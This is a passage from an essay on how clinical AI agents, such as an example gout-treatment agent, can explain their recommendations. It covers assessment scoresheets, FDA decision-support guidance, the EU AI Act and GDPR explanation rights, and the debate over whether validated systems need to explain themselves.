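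Winikoff and colleagues suggest the reverse check, which is to look for two cases that share everything the explanation mentions but in which the system behaves differently. Suppose two patients both have diabetes and an eGFR of 25. The agent gives each patient the drug they took for their last flare, which was colchicine for one and prednisolone for the other. If the agent cites only kidney function and diabetes to explain the first choice, it has left out whatever made the difference. A tester can run this check on any agent without access to its internals.

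### A scoresheet for explainability

Hospitals also need a way to compare products before they buy one. The one-page scoresheet by Winikoff and colleagues is meant for assessing existing systems and for specifying what a new one must explain. Before filling it in, the assessor identifies who will use the explanations, what they need them for and what could go wrong. A GP, for example, needs less detail about how the agent works than an official who certifies it.

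An older standard, IEEE P7001, covers transparency more broadly but explanations in less detail. Its worked example is a medical diagnosis system, which must give clinicians interactive information about how it works and answer "why?" and "what if?" questions. Winikoff and colleagues point out that this assessment doesn't cover whether the answers match the system's actual reasons. Their scoresheet has an item for this, called veracity, which requires the assessor to record whether the explanations are reliable and why.

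Here are the main items for the gout agent and for a general-purpose language model doing the same job. The entries are illustrative:

| Item | Gout agent with explicit plans | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and training data | Hospital can inspect the code, and there is no training data | Usually neither |
| Access to developers and medical experts | Both | Hospital's own experts only |
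| Reliability of explanations | High, because a program builds them from the log and testers have changed beliefs to confirm them | Low, unless the developer has evidence |
| How the system works | Goal-plan tree with its cut-offs | General description |
| How well it works | Known gaps listed, such as injections, but no results from patients yet | Scores on medical exam questions |
| Can the user ask follow-up questions? | Yes | Yes |
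| Does the explanation suit the listener? | No, the GP and the patient get the same one | Yes |
| Scope of the explanation | "Naproxen stays ruled out at any eGFR below 30" | Whatever the model writes |
| Concepts used | Beliefs, goals, actions and preferences | Any of these, in words |
| Questions about the past | Did you, why, why not, why this instead of that | All of these |
| Questions about the future and "what if?" | Will you book a review? What if the eGFR were 45? What would make naproxen available? | All of these |
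| Who produces the explanation | The system | The system |

The language model does at least as well on several rows, which matches what Winikoff and colleagues found when they asked ChatGPT to plan a visit to Wellington and then explain its choices. It answered a wide range of questions, although they had expected it to do badly. But when they asked why it hadn't recommended a particular café, it mostly listed reasons to go there, a problem that ticking a box for "why not?" wouldn't reveal. They also had no information about whether its answers reflected its actual reasons. I would therefore treat reliability as a condition for buying the agent, since the other rows are of little use if the explanations are made up.

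Winikoff and colleagues filled in the scoresheet for six systems and suggest that regulators might use it to set requirements for a whole sector. Because only they have used it so far, nobody knows whether two hospitals would fill it in the same way for the same product.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, explaining a recommendation can help keep software from counting as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations,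 so that he or she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The guidance isn't binding, and developers may satisfy the last criterion in other ways than those it recommends. Goals and plans would supply some of what the FDA recommends:

| The FDA recommends | The gout agent's explanation supplies | The developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The product's purpose, users and patients | The goal of this one recommendation | Who the product is for |
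| The inputs and their quality | An eGFR of 25, with the sample date | How recent a result must be |
| A plain account of the method, its data and its testing | The conditions and preferences the agent applied | Where these came from and how well the agent performs |
| Facts about this patient, including what is missing or unknown | The beliefs behind the choice | A warning if, say, the medication list is incomplete |
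| Identified sources, such as a guideline with its date or version | Nothing, unless someone stored the source | The guideline or review behind each rule |

One of the FDA's examples is close to the gout case. A program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, describes how the patient's data match the criteria in practice guidelines, and reports any expected data that are missing. An explanation built from a goal-plan tree can describe that match with little change. In another example, a program ranks depression treatments by outcomes in a database of studies, but fails because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. A gout agent might fail similarly if it justified choosing colchicine by citing the patient's diabetes but didn't name the review behind that preference.

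The FDA doesn't ask for the goal behind each recommendation, so a program with no goals could also pass. It recommends putting the most important information first to avoid overload, and notes that developers may sometimes need usability tests. But someone who can review the basis for advice may still not notice that the advice is wrong, as the experiments in the previous section showed.

The gout agent might not meet another criterion because it recommends only one drug. Under the 2022 guidance, exempt software had to offer a list of options. Critics complained that this made developers invent choices where clinical guidelines recommended only one, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is clinically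 appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Prednisolone would also be reasonable for the gout patient, so a ranked list with reasons would be legally safer and more useful to the GP.

Some of the agent's other functions, such as reading the ultrasound image and advising the patient directly, would probably count as devices however well it explained them. The exemption also doesn't cover urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. One of the FDA's examples is software that assesses the risk of digoxin poisoning and recommends an antidote. An agent that diagnosed colchicine poisoning from a patient's vomiting seems similar. Software that counts as a device is still legal, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective.

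### Rights to an explanation in Europe

The EU's AI Act contains a right to explanation, but it probably wouldn't help the gout patient. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

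However, this applies only to systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare. Medical devices usually become high-risk through the product laws in Annex I instead. A patient might therefore have the right if a hospital refused them a service on an eligibility program's advice, but probably not if they received advice about colchicine.

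The high-risk rules aren't in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS lists medical devices among the Annex I products. Article 86 wasn't postponed, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which was, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

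From August 2028, the EU AI Act will require high-risk medical devices to be transparent enough for hospitals to interpret their output and use it properly. Goals, plans and dated beliefs should help with that. The European Union has also allowed the Commission to limit some of the Act's duties where product law already gives equal protection, so the details could change.

If Article 86 did apply, a goal-driven explanation would cover the main elements of the decision but not the AI's role in it. The hospital would have to add something like "The agent recommended colchicine, and your GP checked the kidney result and agreed." BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must also enable people to challenge the decision. To do so, a patient would need to see the eGFR and its date, since "we wanted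 to protect your kidneys" gives them nothing to check.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to refer mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR restricts significant decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, and entitles people to information about the logic behind them. Scholars have long disputed whether this amounts to a right to a detailed explanation, as *The Right to Explanation* (2025) notes. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely agreed that it does. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring case, it held that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court added that telling someone how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

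The agent could produce that kind of answer from the test with an eGFR of 45. A plausible justification that played no part in the decision wouldn't meet the court's standard. But the gout patient's GP makes the final decision, so these rules probably don't apply. They might apply if the GP approved every recommendation without reviewing it, or if the agent renewed prescriptions by itself.

### Does a tested system need to explain itself?

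Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. One could argue that an AI system with equally good trial results needs no explanation either. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) calls this the Validation View and cites Ghassemi and colleagues among its supporters. The finding that written reasons can make people more likely to follow wrong advice lends support to this view.

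Supporters of the Validation View also object that explanations added afterwards may not give the real reasons for a decision. This objection is much weaker for an agent whose explanations are based on its own log. They add that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model but not what the model detected there, so clinicians tend to assume that it detected what they would have seen. Holm replies that text can supply some of this missing information.

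Holm's main argument is that testing isn't enough when patient and doctor have to decide together, though it may be enough for some other decisions. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor knows that the system is accurate and knows what side effects to expect, but can't tell her why this treatment is more likely to work than the alternatives.

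I find this persuasive, with one reservation. The woman needs to know how the treatments compare, and her doctor might find that out from published trials without any explanation from the system. The system's reasons matter most when the published evidence doesn't support its ranking. The doctor then has to work out whether the system has detected something unusual about her or made a mistake.

The comparison with drugs is also a weaker objection to goal-driven explanations than it first seems. A doctor who doesn't know how a drug works still knows what it is for, how to give it and who shouldn't take it. This knowledge is much more like a goal, a plan and its conditions than an account of the mechanism. A supporter of the Validation View could reply that a drug's label gives this information once, for everyone. But the gout agent's advice also depends on what it believes about each patient,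 and the GP couldn't learn from a label or trial average that this patient's eGFR result was eight months old.

A trial also cannot determine how a patient ranks her goals. Holm gives the example of Hannah, who might reject the treatment with the best results because it would stop her from doing something she values.

For generative AI, American regulators are considering an approach that relies heavily on testing. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that proposes assessing such devices partly the way doctors are trained and evaluated. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the proposed tests, which start with standard benchmarks. Developers might then run the device on past patients' data, have it work silently alongside clinicians, or carry out a prospective study. The tests would be stricter for systems that act with less supervision or could do more harm.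 The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper doesn't change any policy. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

The comparison with medical training also supports explanation, since examiners ask trainee doctors for their reasons as well as their answers. A hospital can test the explanations along with the advice, so it doesn't have to choose between the two views. A trial of the gout agent could show some GPs only the recommendation and others the recommendation with its goals, beliefs and dates. The researchers could plant a few old eGFR results and count how many GPs in each group noticed them.
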